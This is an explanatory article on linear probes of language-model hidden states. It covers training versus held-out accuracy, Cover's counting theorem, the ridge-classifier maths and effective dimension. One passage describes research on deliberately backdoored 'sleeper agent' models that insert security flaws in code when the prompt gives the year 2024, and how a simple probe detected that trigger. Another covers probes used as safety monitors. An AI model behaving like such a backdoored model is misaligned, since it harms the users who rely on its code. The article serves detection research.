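# Linear probes with few prompts: separating hidden states versus generalising to new ones

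## Linear probes and the two questions their accuracy can answer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) fitted a probe to separate politically sensitive prompts from matched controls, and it labelled all 48 training prompts correctly. Frank then shuffled the labels at random and got a perfect score again. The shuffled labels had no meaning, so the second score cannot reflect anything the model represents. This makes the first score hard to interpret too.

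Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, in work on image models. Researchers have since used them to look inside language models for signs of things such as truth, deception and harmful requests. The method takes little compute, and its result is usually a single percentage. The meaning of that percentage depends on which prompts were used.

### From a prompt to one vector

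A language model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, using that token and the ones before it. A token's vector after each layer is its hidden state at that layer, which many papers call an activation. The number of coordinates in a hidden state, d, is the same at every layer of the models discussed here.

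Sahoo, Jain and colleagues probed Qwen3-14B in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026). The model has 40 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of d = 5,120 numbers. Each token has 41 hidden states, counting the vector that enters the first layer, so a 20-token prompt produces 820 of them, or about 4.2 million numbers. A probe normally needs only one vector per prompt. Sahoo and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of the input, as did Frank. This is a common choice because only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. Researchers must also choose a layer, and they often fit a separate probe at each one.

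Other papers reduce the tokens' hidden states to one vector differently. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the hidden states of the last eight tokens. Its models include Llama-3.1-8B, with a d of 4,096, and two larger Qwen models, with a d of 5,120. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) concatenates the last token's hidden state with the average over all tokens, which doubles the probe's input to 8,192 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.

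The number of labelled prompts, n, also matters. In Frank's study, n was 48 and d was 4,096 for one of the models, or about 85 coordinates per prompt.

### What the probe computes

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state, plus a single extra number, the intercept. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and adds the intercept. With x for the hidden state, w for the list of weights (the weight vector) and b for the intercept:

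score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. The points that score zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3, and the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary. Tsatsos notes that moving a hidden state at right angles to the weight vector leaves the score unchanged, so the score depends on the hidden state's position along only one of thousands of directions.

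Fitting the probe means choosing its weights and intercept from labelled prompts. Frank used a ridge classifier, a method described in *Linear Models*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn. The classifier codes the two labels as +1 and −1 and looks for weights whose scores come close to those codes, measured by squared error. It also adds a ridge penalty based on the squared size of the weights. Without this penalty, the fit may put very large weights on coordinates that hardly vary, if that brings the scores a little closer to the labels. The penalty keeps the weights smaller but makes the errors somewhat larger. Its strength is set by λ. When λ is zero there is no penalty, and as λ grows the penalty pushes all the weights towards zero. The penalty does not reduce the number of coordinates available to the probe.

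Logistic regression, which Tsatsos and Sahoo and colleagues used, replaces squared error with a measure based on predicted probabilities. A simpler method subtracts one group of prompts' average hidden state from the other's and uses the difference as the weight vector. All of these methods draw a flat boundary.

### How researchers score a probe

Training accuracy is the share of correct labels on the prompts used to fit the probe. A probe that is fitted on six prompts and labels all six correctly has a training accuracy of 100%. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* calls it "a methodological mistake" to judge a classifier by its training accuracy, since a program that repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly without being able to label new examples.

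Held-out accuracy is the share of correct labels on prompts not used to fit or choose the probe. If a researcher fits a probe on 40 prompts, tests it on 8 others, and finds that it labels 6 of the 8 correctly, its held-out accuracy is 75%. With so few test prompts, the figure is coarse because each prompt accounts for 12.5 percentage points.

Cross-validation lets a researcher use every prompt in a small collection for testing without testing any probe on its own training prompts. With 48 prompts, for example, the researcher divides them into six groups of eight, called folds, fits a probe on five folds and tests it on the sixth, then repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The result is the average of the six scores. This average describes six slightly different probes, each fitted on 40 prompts, rather than one probe fitted on all 48. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the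 extreme case, in which each fold is a single prompt.

Many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it, with ties counting half. Suppose two harmful requests score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and −1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves AUROC at 0.75, but every prompt is then above the threshold of zero and classified as harmful, so accuracy drops from 75% to 50%. AUROC measures only the ordering, so it cannot reveal a badly placed threshold. Like accuracy, it means little on the training prompts.

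### Dividing these prompts, sorting new ones

Measuring a probe's accuracy can answer two questions. The first is whether a flat boundary can divide the training prompts' hidden states according to their labels. A training accuracy of 100% proves that it can, which means the two groups are linearly separable. The second is whether the same boundary would also sort new prompts correctly, which is called generalisation. Testing this requires held-out prompts.

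A toy case shows how the answers can differ. It has six prompts and a model whose hidden states have only two coordinates. Each prompt has two labels, its topic and the result of a coin toss.

| Prompt | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Topic | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I boil an egg? | 2 | 1 | food | heads |
| How do I thicken a soup? | 3 | −1 | food | tails |
| Which flour suits white bread? | 2 | −2 | food | tails |
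| How do I reset a router? | −2 | 2 | technology | heads |
| Why does my laptop overheat? | −3 | 1 | technology | heads |
| What does a graphics card do? | −2 | −1 | technology | tails |

A probe with weights (1, 0) and intercept 0 scores each prompt by its first coordinate. A positive score means food, and the probe classifies all six topics correctly. A probe with weights (0, 1) uses the second coordinate instead, with a positive score meaning heads, and it classifies all six tosses correctly. Both probes have 100% training accuracy.

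A seventh prompt, "How do I peel garlic?", has the hidden state (3, 1). The topic probe scores it 3, which means food, and the coin probe scores it 1, which means heads. Over many new prompts, the coin probe will be right about half the time, because a coin toss has no connection with the prompt. The topic probe will keep working as long as food and technology prompts still differ in the first coordinate.

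A straight line can reproduce 32 of the 64 possible sequences of heads and tails for these six points, so the coin labels had an even chance of fitting. With a few dozen prompts and thousands of coordinates, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, which is how Frank could get a perfect score from shuffled ones. Under six-fold cross-validation, accuracy on the same shuffled labels fell to about 50%.

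Generalisation is always relative to some population of prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did not generalise well to long ones. Such a probe can have high held-out accuracy on short prompts and still fail in use. A related problem arises when the two groups of prompts come from different sources. As Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability*, a probe will use anything that separates the groups, including style or topic. If the held-out prompts come from the same two sources, they differ in the same way, so accuracy stays high.

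### Why the prompts are few

Running a prompt through a model takes little compute, but good labelled prompts are harder to get. This is particularly true when the researcher wants pairs that differ in one property and as little else as possible, which often have to be written by hand. Frank used 24 prompts on politically sensitive topics such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and paired each with a factually equivalent control on another subject, for 48 in total. Whether a set of prompts is small also depends on d, the number of coordinates in a hidden state. Sahoo and colleagues had 750 tasks, a fairly large number for this kind of work, but d was still almost seven times that.

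The other reason is that the behaviour may be rare. Someone who wants to detect a model that behaves well in training and later sabotages its users may have no examples of the sabotage to train on. In a 2024 post, Anthropic tried to get round this using models it had deliberately built as "sleeper agents". One of them wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers fitted a probe on two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They subtracted one text's final-token hidden state from the other's and used the difference as the probe's weight vector. On separate test prompts, the probe distinguished those that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%.

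With only two training points (n = 2), separability provides no evidence, since a flat boundary can divide any two distinct points. All the evidence in this experiment comes from the test prompts, and it is strong, so a tiny training set does not rule out generalisation. How far the result extends to other models is much less certain, because the researchers found that the difference between safe and triggering prompts was unusually prominent in the hidden states, and they suspected that their method of planting the behaviour had contributed to this.

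### What researchers use probes for

Much of the academic work uses probes to support claims about representation, meaning what a model encodes and in what form. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, describe the usual procedure for vision models, which is to fit a linear probe and, if it does well, conclude that the property is represented. They consider this too permissive. In their simulation, a linear probe could recover the two numbers underlying each input almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once the network was about 100 units wide. A claim about representation therefore needs more evidence than separability, and usually more than held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy does at least vary with the property under study. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a comparison of probing methods, a standard logistic probe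 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 65.5% test accuracy across layers on one dataset and 93.7% on another.

Monitoring is a more practical use. The model already computes its hidden states, so using a probe to check them for harmful requests adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model could double that cost. Work by Kramár and colleagues contributed to probes that Google now runs on Gemini. In the safeguards that Anthropic developed for Claude, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A monitor's accuracy matters only on new prompts, because the prompts used to train it are already labelled. The threshold also matters, since it determines how many harmless requests the monitor flags.

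Other researchers use the weight vector, or the difference between the two group averages, as a direction in the space of hidden states. They add it to the hidden states or remove it while the model generates text, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Perfect training accuracy is a poor guide to which direction to use, because many directions can achieve it on the same prompts. In the toy table, weights of (1, 0) and (1, 0.9) both separate food from technology without error, although the directions are 42 degrees apart. One would classify a new prompt with the hidden state (1, −2) as food and the other as technology.

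## Why a ridge classifier fits any labelling of a few prompts

There are 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, ways to give each of 48 prompts one of two labels. If the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates and no hidden state is a linear combination of the others, each of these labellings can be reproduced by some flat boundary. Whether a ridge classifier finds such a boundary depends on how large its penalty λ is relative to the magnitude of the hidden states.

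### Counting the labellings

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of n points a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce. A probe has a boundary of this kind when its intercept is zero. If the points are in general position, a condition explained below, the number depends only on n and d:

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

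Here (n−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n−1, which is zero when k is larger than n−1.

The proof adds one point at a time. Any boundary that reproduces a labelling of the first n points also puts the new point on one side, so every separable labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some boundary that reproduces it passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then moves the point to either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so C(n, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. This gives C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and the formula follows because a single point has two labellings.

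With n = 48 and d = 4,096, the sum includes every coefficient from (47 choose 0) to (47 choose 47). These add up to 2⁴⁷, and doubling gives 2⁴⁸, the number of possible labellings, so every labelling is separable. The same is true whenever n is at most d. At n = 2d, the sum covers exactly half of a symmetrical row of coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable. For d = 4,096, this happens at 8,192 prompts, and the separable share falls from about 98% at 8,000 prompts to about 1% at 8,400.

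An intercept acts like the weight on an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every prompt, so d+1 replaces d in the formula. The six prompts in the toy table have two coordinates each, so the formula gives C(6, 3) = 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32, which matches the 32 separable sequences of heads and tails.

### General position and the VC dimension

Points are in general position if every set of up to d of them is linearly independent, so no point is a weighted sum of the others in its set. When n is at most d, this means that all n points are linearly independent, and Cover's result reduces to linear algebra. The probe has d weights and must satisfy n equations, one for each prompt. If the hidden states are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for any labels. Points drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, are in general position with probability 1.

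The toy prompts are an exception if the probe has no intercept. Each food prompt has a technology prompt exactly opposite it, as (2, 1) has (−2, −1). A boundary through the origin separates opposite points, so the labels of the three food prompts determine the other three. Only 6 labellings are therefore possible, whereas the formula gives 12 for n = 6 and d = 2. With an intercept, the condition is that no three points lie on one line. The toy prompts meet this condition, so all 32 labellings are possible.

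The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the classifier can fit every possible labelling of them. For a linear probe with an intercept it is d+1, or 4,097 when d is 4,096. In two dimensions it is 3, since a line can divide three points in all eight ways unless they lie in a row, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen. If a particular set of 48 hidden states is linearly independent, a linear probe can fit every labelling of it. A VC dimension of 4,097 is not enough to guarantee this, because it requires only one favourable arrangement of points.

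### The ridge solution with one equation per prompt

A separating boundary may need large weights, which the ridge penalty discourages. To see how much this matters, write X for the table of hidden states, with one row per prompt, and y for the list of labels, each +1 or −1. Without an intercept, ridge regression chooses the weight vector w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives λw = Xᵀ(y − Xw), where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training hidden states, w = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, or Xᵀa for short. The coefficient on each prompt is that prompt's remaining error divided by λ, so a = (y − Xw)/λ.

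Substituting Xᵀa for w turns this into λa = y − XXᵀa. The product XXᵀ is the Gram matrix K, an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of hidden states i and j (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results). Solving for a gives

a = (K + λI)⁻¹y

and the errors left on the training labels, called residuals, are

y − Xw = λ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where I is the identity matrix. The problem now has 48 unknowns rather than 4,096, and the hidden states enter only through their inner products.

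A training prompt gets the correct label if its residual is smaller than 1 in size, because its score then has the same sign as its label. The residuals depend on the eigenvalues of K. K has n perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue μ ≥ 0. Along each eigenvector, the fit reproduces a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the labels and leaves λ/(μ + λ) as residual. With λ = 1, an eigenvalue of 1,000 leaves about 0.1% as residual, and an eigenvalue of 0.01 leaves about 99%.

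As a vector, the labels have length √n. The length of the residual vector is therefore at most √n × λ/(μ_min + λ), where μ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. If this is below 1, every single residual is below 1 too. Rearranging gives a guarantee that every training label is fitted:

μ_min > λ(√n − 1)

At n = 48 the right-hand side is about 5.9λ. The condition is stricter than necessary, and many prompt sets that fail it still get a perfect fit. It combines two worst cases, in which the labels lie entirely along the weakest eigenvector and the residual falls entirely on one prompt. These cannot both happen, because labels along a single eigenvector give a residual proportional to the labels, and since the labels are ±1, that residual is spread evenly over the prompts.

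The condition changes slightly with an intercept. Ridge software normally leaves the intercept out of the penalty, which is equivalent to subtracting the average hidden state from every row of X and the average label from every label before fitting. K then always has one eigenvalue of zero, so the condition as written could never hold. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue has n equal entries, and the centred labels have no component along it, so the condition applies only to the smallest of the other n−1 eigenvalues. This is never lower than the smallest eigenvalue of the original K, so a set of prompts that meets the condition without an intercept also meets it with one.

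### Why λ = 1 barely restrains the fit

Whether a value of λ is large or small depends on the eigenvalues of K, which grow with the squared length of the hidden states. Researchers often standardise hidden states before fitting, shifting and rescaling each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training prompts. The average squared length is then d. For 48 prompts with 4,096 coordinates, the 47 eigenvalues that matter average about 4,180. At λ = 1, the classifier fits any labelling if the smallest of them exceeds 5.9.

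A ridge classifier can fit arbitrary labels even when the prompts' hidden states are very similar. Suppose every hidden state has a squared length of 4,000 and every pair has an inner product of 3,600, so the angle between any two is about 26 degrees. All but one of the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products are then 4,000 − 3,600 = 400. If there are 24 labels of each kind, the classifier gives every training prompt a score of 400/401, or about 0.998, times its label, however the labels are assigned.

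Standardising does not change whether a set of points is linearly separable. Shifting and linearly transforming points preserves linear separability as long as the transformation does not collapse any dimension (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*). Standardising does change K, however, and therefore the effect of a given λ.

Whether ridge regression classifies every training prompt correctly can depend on how large the penalty λ is relative to the hidden states. Suppose a probe with no intercept is trained on two prompts, one with hidden state (1, 0) and label +1, and the other with hidden state (3, 1) and label −1. Weights of (1, −4) reproduce both labels. Ridge regression with λ = 1 instead gives weights of (−1/13, −5/13), so the first prompt scores −1/13, which has the wrong sign. If all the coordinates are ten times larger and λ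 stays at 1, the first prompt scores 0.88 and both predicted labels are correct.

### Prompts with nothing in common

In an extreme case, the hidden states are mutually orthogonal, meaning that every pair has an inner product of zero. K then has the squared lengths on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the equations separate and each prompt can be solved by itself. Without an intercept, a prompt with squared length s and label y gets the coefficient y/(s + λ) and the score

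y × s/(s + λ)

The score always has the correct sign, whatever the labels and however large λ is. With s = 4,000 and λ = 1, it is 0.99975 times the label.

Suppose a new prompt's hidden state is orthogonal to those of all the training prompts. Its score is a weighted sum of its inner products with the training hidden states, which are all zero, so the score is zero. The probe therefore gives no information about the new prompt's label, despite its perfect training accuracy. An intercept adds little. If the hidden states all have the same length, the new prompt's score is the average training label, which is zero for a balanced set and otherwise favours the more common label.

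Real hidden states are not orthogonal, and a new prompt's hidden state usually overlaps partly with those of the training prompts. But 48 prompts span at most 48 of the 4,096 dimensions, and any part of a new hidden state outside that span has no effect on the score of a ridge probe without an intercept. If the new hidden state is linearly independent of the 48 training states, boundaries that fit all the training labels can give it either label. The ridge penalty determines which of these boundaries is used, and whether that boundary labels the new prompt correctly depends on how its hidden state is related to the training states.

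### When the fit fails

No classifier can separate two identical hidden states that have different labels. Identical states can easily occur in the earliest layers if the probe reads the last token. In Llama and Qwen models, the vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token, because these models encode word order inside the layers. If every prompt ends with a question mark, or with the same marker that opens the model's reply, all the last-token vectors are identical at that stage. A probe must give them all the same score, so its training accuracy on balanced labels is 50%.

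After the first layer, the last token's vector contains information from the earlier tokens, so the hidden states are no longer identical. If they differ only slightly, the ridge classifier may fail to find a separating boundary even when one exists. The smallest eigenvalue of K is at most half the squared distance between any two hidden states. If two hidden states are 0.1 apart, that eigenvalue is at most 0.005, and the guarantee for 48 prompts requires λ below about 0.0008. Standardising can remove the problem because it magnifies small differences.

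A very large λ can also produce training errors on separable points, as in the two-prompt example. As λ grows, the direction of the weight vector approaches that of the sum of the positive prompts' hidden states minus the sum of the negative ones. With equal numbers of each, this vector points the same way as the difference between the two group averages. A prompt that resembles the opposite group more than its own can then be misclassified.

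Finally, there may be too many prompts for the number of dimensions that the hidden states really occupy. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended Cover's theorem to this situation. If all the points lie in an r-dimensional subspace and are in general position within it, the number of separable labellings is C(n, r), regardless of d. Without general position inside the subspace, the number is smaller still. For 48 prompts and a boundary through the origin, the formula gives:

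| Dimensions the hidden states span (r) | Share of all labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 80,000 |
| 20 | 12% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 30 | 96% |
| 48 | 100% |

If 48 hidden states lay in a 10-dimensional subspace, a perfect fit would be very unlikely for random labels and would need an explanation. The halfway point is again at twice the number of dimensions, counting the dimensions the data span rather than the coordinates in the hidden state. Häberle and Bölcskei call this the separation capacity. Unlike the VC dimension, it describes almost all sets of points drawn from the data, not just the most favourable one.

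The span can have many more dimensions than there are quantities that vary in the data. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve but spans a plane. Häberle and Bölcskei found that curved data sets allow more labellings when they spread over more directions, even if their intrinsic dimension stays the same. A probe may therefore be able to fit arbitrary labels even when only a few underlying features of the prompts vary, provided that the model encodes those features along curved paths.

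In most cases, a few directions carry most of the variation in hidden states and the rest carry a little, so the effective dimension can be far below d. The small variations are enough to keep 48 hidden states linearly independent, which means a separating boundary exists for every labelling. But a ridge classifier makes little use of directions whose eigenvalues are far below λ. Once n is well above the number of directions with larger eigenvalues, the classifier starts to make training errors on arbitrary labels.

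### How often real hidden states are separable

*RAPTOR* checked separability on six datasets of labelled text, including hate speech, sarcastic headlines, and true and false statements about cities. For each dataset, it standardised the training examples' hidden states at 28 layers and fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. It used three settings that penalised training errors very heavily, and counted a layer as separable if any setting produced no errors.

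By this measure, 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer were separable. The number of separable layers ranged from 22 of 28 for CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, to all 28 for the headlines. A second method, the perceptron, corrects its weights after each mistake. It reached zero errors in 144 cases within 2,000 passes through the data.

The true number may be higher than 152. Zero errors show that a separating boundary exists, but the search can miss a boundary that does exist. The researchers report that many runs stopped before the solver had converged, and they treat the check as a diagnostic rather than as proof.

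These training sets were much larger than 48 prompts, and we can estimate their sizes from the paper's accuracy figures. For the statements about cities, the ridge probe's accuracies are averages over five random splits, and all are multiples of one-fifteenth of a percentage point, which suggests 300 test examples in each split. Since 20% of each dataset was used for testing and 64% for training, this implies about 960 training examples. The same calculation gives about 2,560 for CounterFact and 3,840 for the headlines.

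The paper's two 28-layer models are Gemma-7B (d = 3,072) and Qwen2.5-7B (d = 3,584). Cover's halfway point for the smaller d is 6,144 examples. If the separability check used the same splits, all three of these training sets were well below that point, and almost any random labelling of points in general position would also have been separable. So the result shows that perfect training fits are common even with thousands of examples, but it is weak evidence that the models represent truth or sarcasm.

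*RAPTOR* uses logistic regression. Without a penalty, logistic regression has no best set of weights on separable data, because scaling up a separating weight vector always improves the fit. A ridge penalty gives the problem a finite solution.

### Labels without meaning

The condition μ_min > λ(√n − 1) does not involve the labels. If a set of hidden states meets it, the ridge classifier fits every labelling of that set, so prompts with the same label need not have anything else in common. For example, if all 48 prompts were questions about baking bread, labelled by whether someone wrote them before or after lunch, the training accuracy would still be 100% as long as their hidden states met the condition.

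There are about 32 trillion ways to label 24 of Frank's 48 prompts positive and the other 24 negative. Only one labels every sensitive prompt positive and every control negative, and one other reverses those labels. If the hidden states meet the condition, a ridge classifier scores 100% on all 32 trillion labellings.

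## When a probe fitted on few prompts predicts new ones

A classifier that can fit any labelling of 48 prompts may still classify new prompts well when the labels are meaningful. Its accuracy on new prompts depends on how far apart the two groups of hidden states are, how much the hidden states vary within each group, and how many directions they vary in.

### Accuracy with equal noise in every direction

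The simplest case uses the mean-difference classifier, whose weight vector is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. Suppose that half of the n prompts belong to each group, and that hidden states scatter around their group's true average with isotropic Gaussian noise, which is independent across coordinates and has the same standard deviation in each, here 1. Measured from their midpoint, the true averages are δ and −δ. The length of δ is s, which is half the distance between the true averages in noise standard deviations.

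A researcher who knew δ could use it as the weight vector and classify a share Φ(s) of new prompts correctly, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. No classifier can exceed this share, which is 84% when s = 1.

In practice, the researcher has to estimate δ from the training prompts. Each group average comes from n/2 prompts, so its noise variance is 2/n in each coordinate, and half the difference between two such averages has noise variance 1/n. The weight vector is therefore w = δ + e, where e is an error with d coordinates. Its squared length is about d/n. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the inner product of w and δ is about s², and the squared length of w is about s² + d/n. The score of a new positive prompt has mean s² and a standard deviation equal to the length of w. This gives

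accuracy ≈ Φ( s² / √(s² + d/n) )

The approximation ignores the small overlap between e and δ and the error in estimating the midpoint. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive the same formula as a special case of a more general theory.

With n = 48 and d = 4,096, d/n is about 85. The last column shows what happens if d is 50 instead:

| s | Ceiling, Φ(s) | Accuracy at d = 4,096 | Accuracy at d = 50 |
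|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 54% | 76% |
| 2 | 98% | 66% | 96% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 99% | over 99.99% |

With 85 coordinates per prompt, a probe can still generalise, but how well depends heavily on s. At s = 1, the probe is almost useless even though the hidden states contain enough information for 84% accuracy. At s = 5, it is almost perfect, although its weight vector is still about 62 degrees from δ.

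Training accuracy is close to 100% in every row, and would be even at s = 0. Each training prompt's own noise is part of the weight vector and moves that prompt's score in the correct direction by about d/n, or 85, while the other noise in the score has a standard deviation of only about 10. A weakly penalised ridge classifier also fits every label. For isotropic noise of this size, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is about 3,260, far above the 5.9 that guarantees a perfect fit at λ = 1. Fitting the labels exactly multiplies the quantity inside Φ by about √(1 − n/d), or 0.994, so the accuracies on new prompts at d = 4,096 stay the same to the nearest percentage point.

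The formula also gives the number of prompts needed for a given accuracy. With d = 4,096, 90% accuracy takes about 12 prompts at s = 5, about 100 at s = 3 and about 710 at s = 2. At s = 1, no number of prompts is enough. Halving s multiplies the number of prompts needed by at least sixteen.

### Effective dimension

The noise in real hidden states is far from isotropic. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states within each group. Its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Repeating the derivation gives

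accuracy ≈ Φ( ‖δ‖² / √(δᵀΣδ + tr(Σ²)/n) )

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances. Because the variances are squared, a few strong directions can outweigh thousands of weak ones.

The participation ratio, one measure of effective dimension, is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals the number of dimensions, d, if all the variances are equal and 1 if all the variation lies along one direction (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 have a participation ratio of 100/82, or about 1.2.

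If the variation within each group is spread evenly over 50 directions, and δ lies within those directions, then 50 replaces d in the first formula. At s = 1, this raises accuracy from 54% to 76%. This gain depends on keeping s fixed. If the length of δ and the total variance stay the same instead, while the variation is concentrated from 4,096 directions into 50, the noise in each direction is much larger, s drops from 1 to 0.11, and accuracy is barely above 50%.

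A low effective dimension therefore helps only if the groups are well separated along the directions that vary. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, studied classifiers trained on few examples of visual concepts. Across most layers of deep neural networks, accuracy rose because the effective dimension rose, but in human visual cortex, differences in accuracy came from the distance between the concepts' centres.

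*Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable “tens-of-shot” classifiers* (Buckmann and Hill, 2024) provides evidence that the separation in language models often lies along the strong directions. Buckmann and Hill trained logistic probes with a ridge penalty on the 4,096-dimensional final hidden states of Llama2 7B, using 17 sentence classification tasks with two to four classes. Average accuracy across the tasks was 69% with 10 training sentences, 75% with 30, 80% with 100 and 83% with 400.

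They then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the hidden states varied most. In the median task, the first direction accounted for 23% of the variance and the first ten for 63%. The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the variance is spread across, therefore cannot exceed 1/0.23², or about 19, in that task. When the training sample was small, probes restricted to a few of these directions could match or slightly outperform probes that used all 4,096 coordinates.

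The way accuracy grows with n also points to a low effective dimension. For the task of recognising ironic tweets, the table compares Buckmann and Hill's results with the isotropic formula, using two pairs of values chosen to match the accuracy at 10 tweets:

| Training tweets | Measured accuracy | Formula, 40 dimensions, s = 1.1 | Formula, 4,096 dimensions, s = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
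| 30 | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| 100 | 82% | 83% | 93% |
| 250 | 85% | 85% | 98% |
| 400 | 86% | 85% | 99% |

With 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, a probe that reached 70% from 10 tweets would be nearly perfect by 400. The measured accuracy levels off much earlier, as it would with about 40 dimensions and two groups that overlap. The figure of 40 is fitted, not measured, and the formula describes a simpler classifier than the one Buckmann and Hill used. The formula fits their spam task less well, even with a much larger value of around 240.

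The wording of the prompt can change the effective dimension. Buckmann and Hill normally placed each sentence inside an instruction such as "Is this tweet ironic?" Without the instruction, the first ten directions carried only 39% of the variance in the median task, and accuracy was lower on most datasets. The effective dimension also depends on the layer and the model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the number of directions needed to explain a given share of the variance changed across layers in similar ways in Llama and Gemma models, but showed the opposite trend in the middle layers of Qwen and Pythia models.

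No single number fully describes the variances. Dobriban and Wager compared two classification problems whose covariance matrices had a similar ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue, and set the class averages so that the best possible error rate was 1% for both. One problem was still far harder than the other for the same type of classifier.

### What λ changes

With equal numbers of each label and an unpenalised intercept, the ridge weight vector has the same direction as

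(S + λI)⁻¹ × (difference between the group averages)

where S is the within-group scatter matrix, which adds up the squares and products of the training prompts' deviations from their own group's average. Along each eigenvector of S, the classifier divides the mean difference by μ + λ, where μ is the scatter in that direction. If λ is much larger than every μ, all directions are divided by nearly the same number, and the result is the mean-difference direction. As λ falls, directions with a lot of scatter lose weight relative to the others. As it approaches zero with d above n, the result approaches an exact fit.

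A small λ helps if the scatter reliably reflects the noise. In a model with two coordinates, a δ of (1, 1), and noise variances of 1 and 9, the mean-difference direction weights both coordinates equally and classifies 74% of new prompts correctly. The best direction gives the noisier coordinate one-ninth the weight of the other and classifies 85% correctly. With 48 prompts, the scatter is about 46 in the first coordinate and 414 in the second. Accuracy is then about 84% with λ = 100 and about 85% with λ near zero.

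With 50 equally noisy coordinates and the same 48 prompts, a small λ is harmful. By chance, the training prompts have no within-group scatter in four of the 50 directions. An exact fit puts all its weight on those four and discards most of the class difference. At s = 1, its accuracy is below 60%, compared with 76% for the mean difference. With 4,096 coordinates, this hardly matters, because the directions without scatter contain almost all of the class difference. A small λ is most harmful when the number of dimensions is close to n.

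Dobriban and Wager give exact limits for the accuracy of this classifier, which statisticians call regularised discriminant analysis. They assume that both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, that n and d grow in a fixed ratio, that the variances stay between fixed positive bounds, and that the class difference is spread at random over the coordinates. The best λ is infinite when the noise is isotropic, but a small positive λ can do much better than either extreme when the coordinates are correlated. In simulations with n = d = 500, the formulas closely matched the measured error.

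For ridge regression, which predicts a number rather than a class, they also give a formula for the best penalty based on the signal strength and the ratio of d to n. They found no equally simple rule for classification, where they describe the penalty as a heuristic. The best penalty also depends on the relative group sizes. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that an infinite penalty is best for two equally common Gaussian groups, but a finite one is best if one group is more common.

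*RAPTOR* tested the effect of the penalty on real hidden states from six models, using six datasets. It compared logistic probes that used a fixed λ, equivalent to scikit-learn's default, with probes whose λ was tuned on separate validation examples. Tuning raised average test accuracy by 3.5 percentage points across all layers, and by 3.1 points at the best layer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was 7.4 points on hate speech, where the probes did relatively badly, but only 0.7 on the easier statements about cities.

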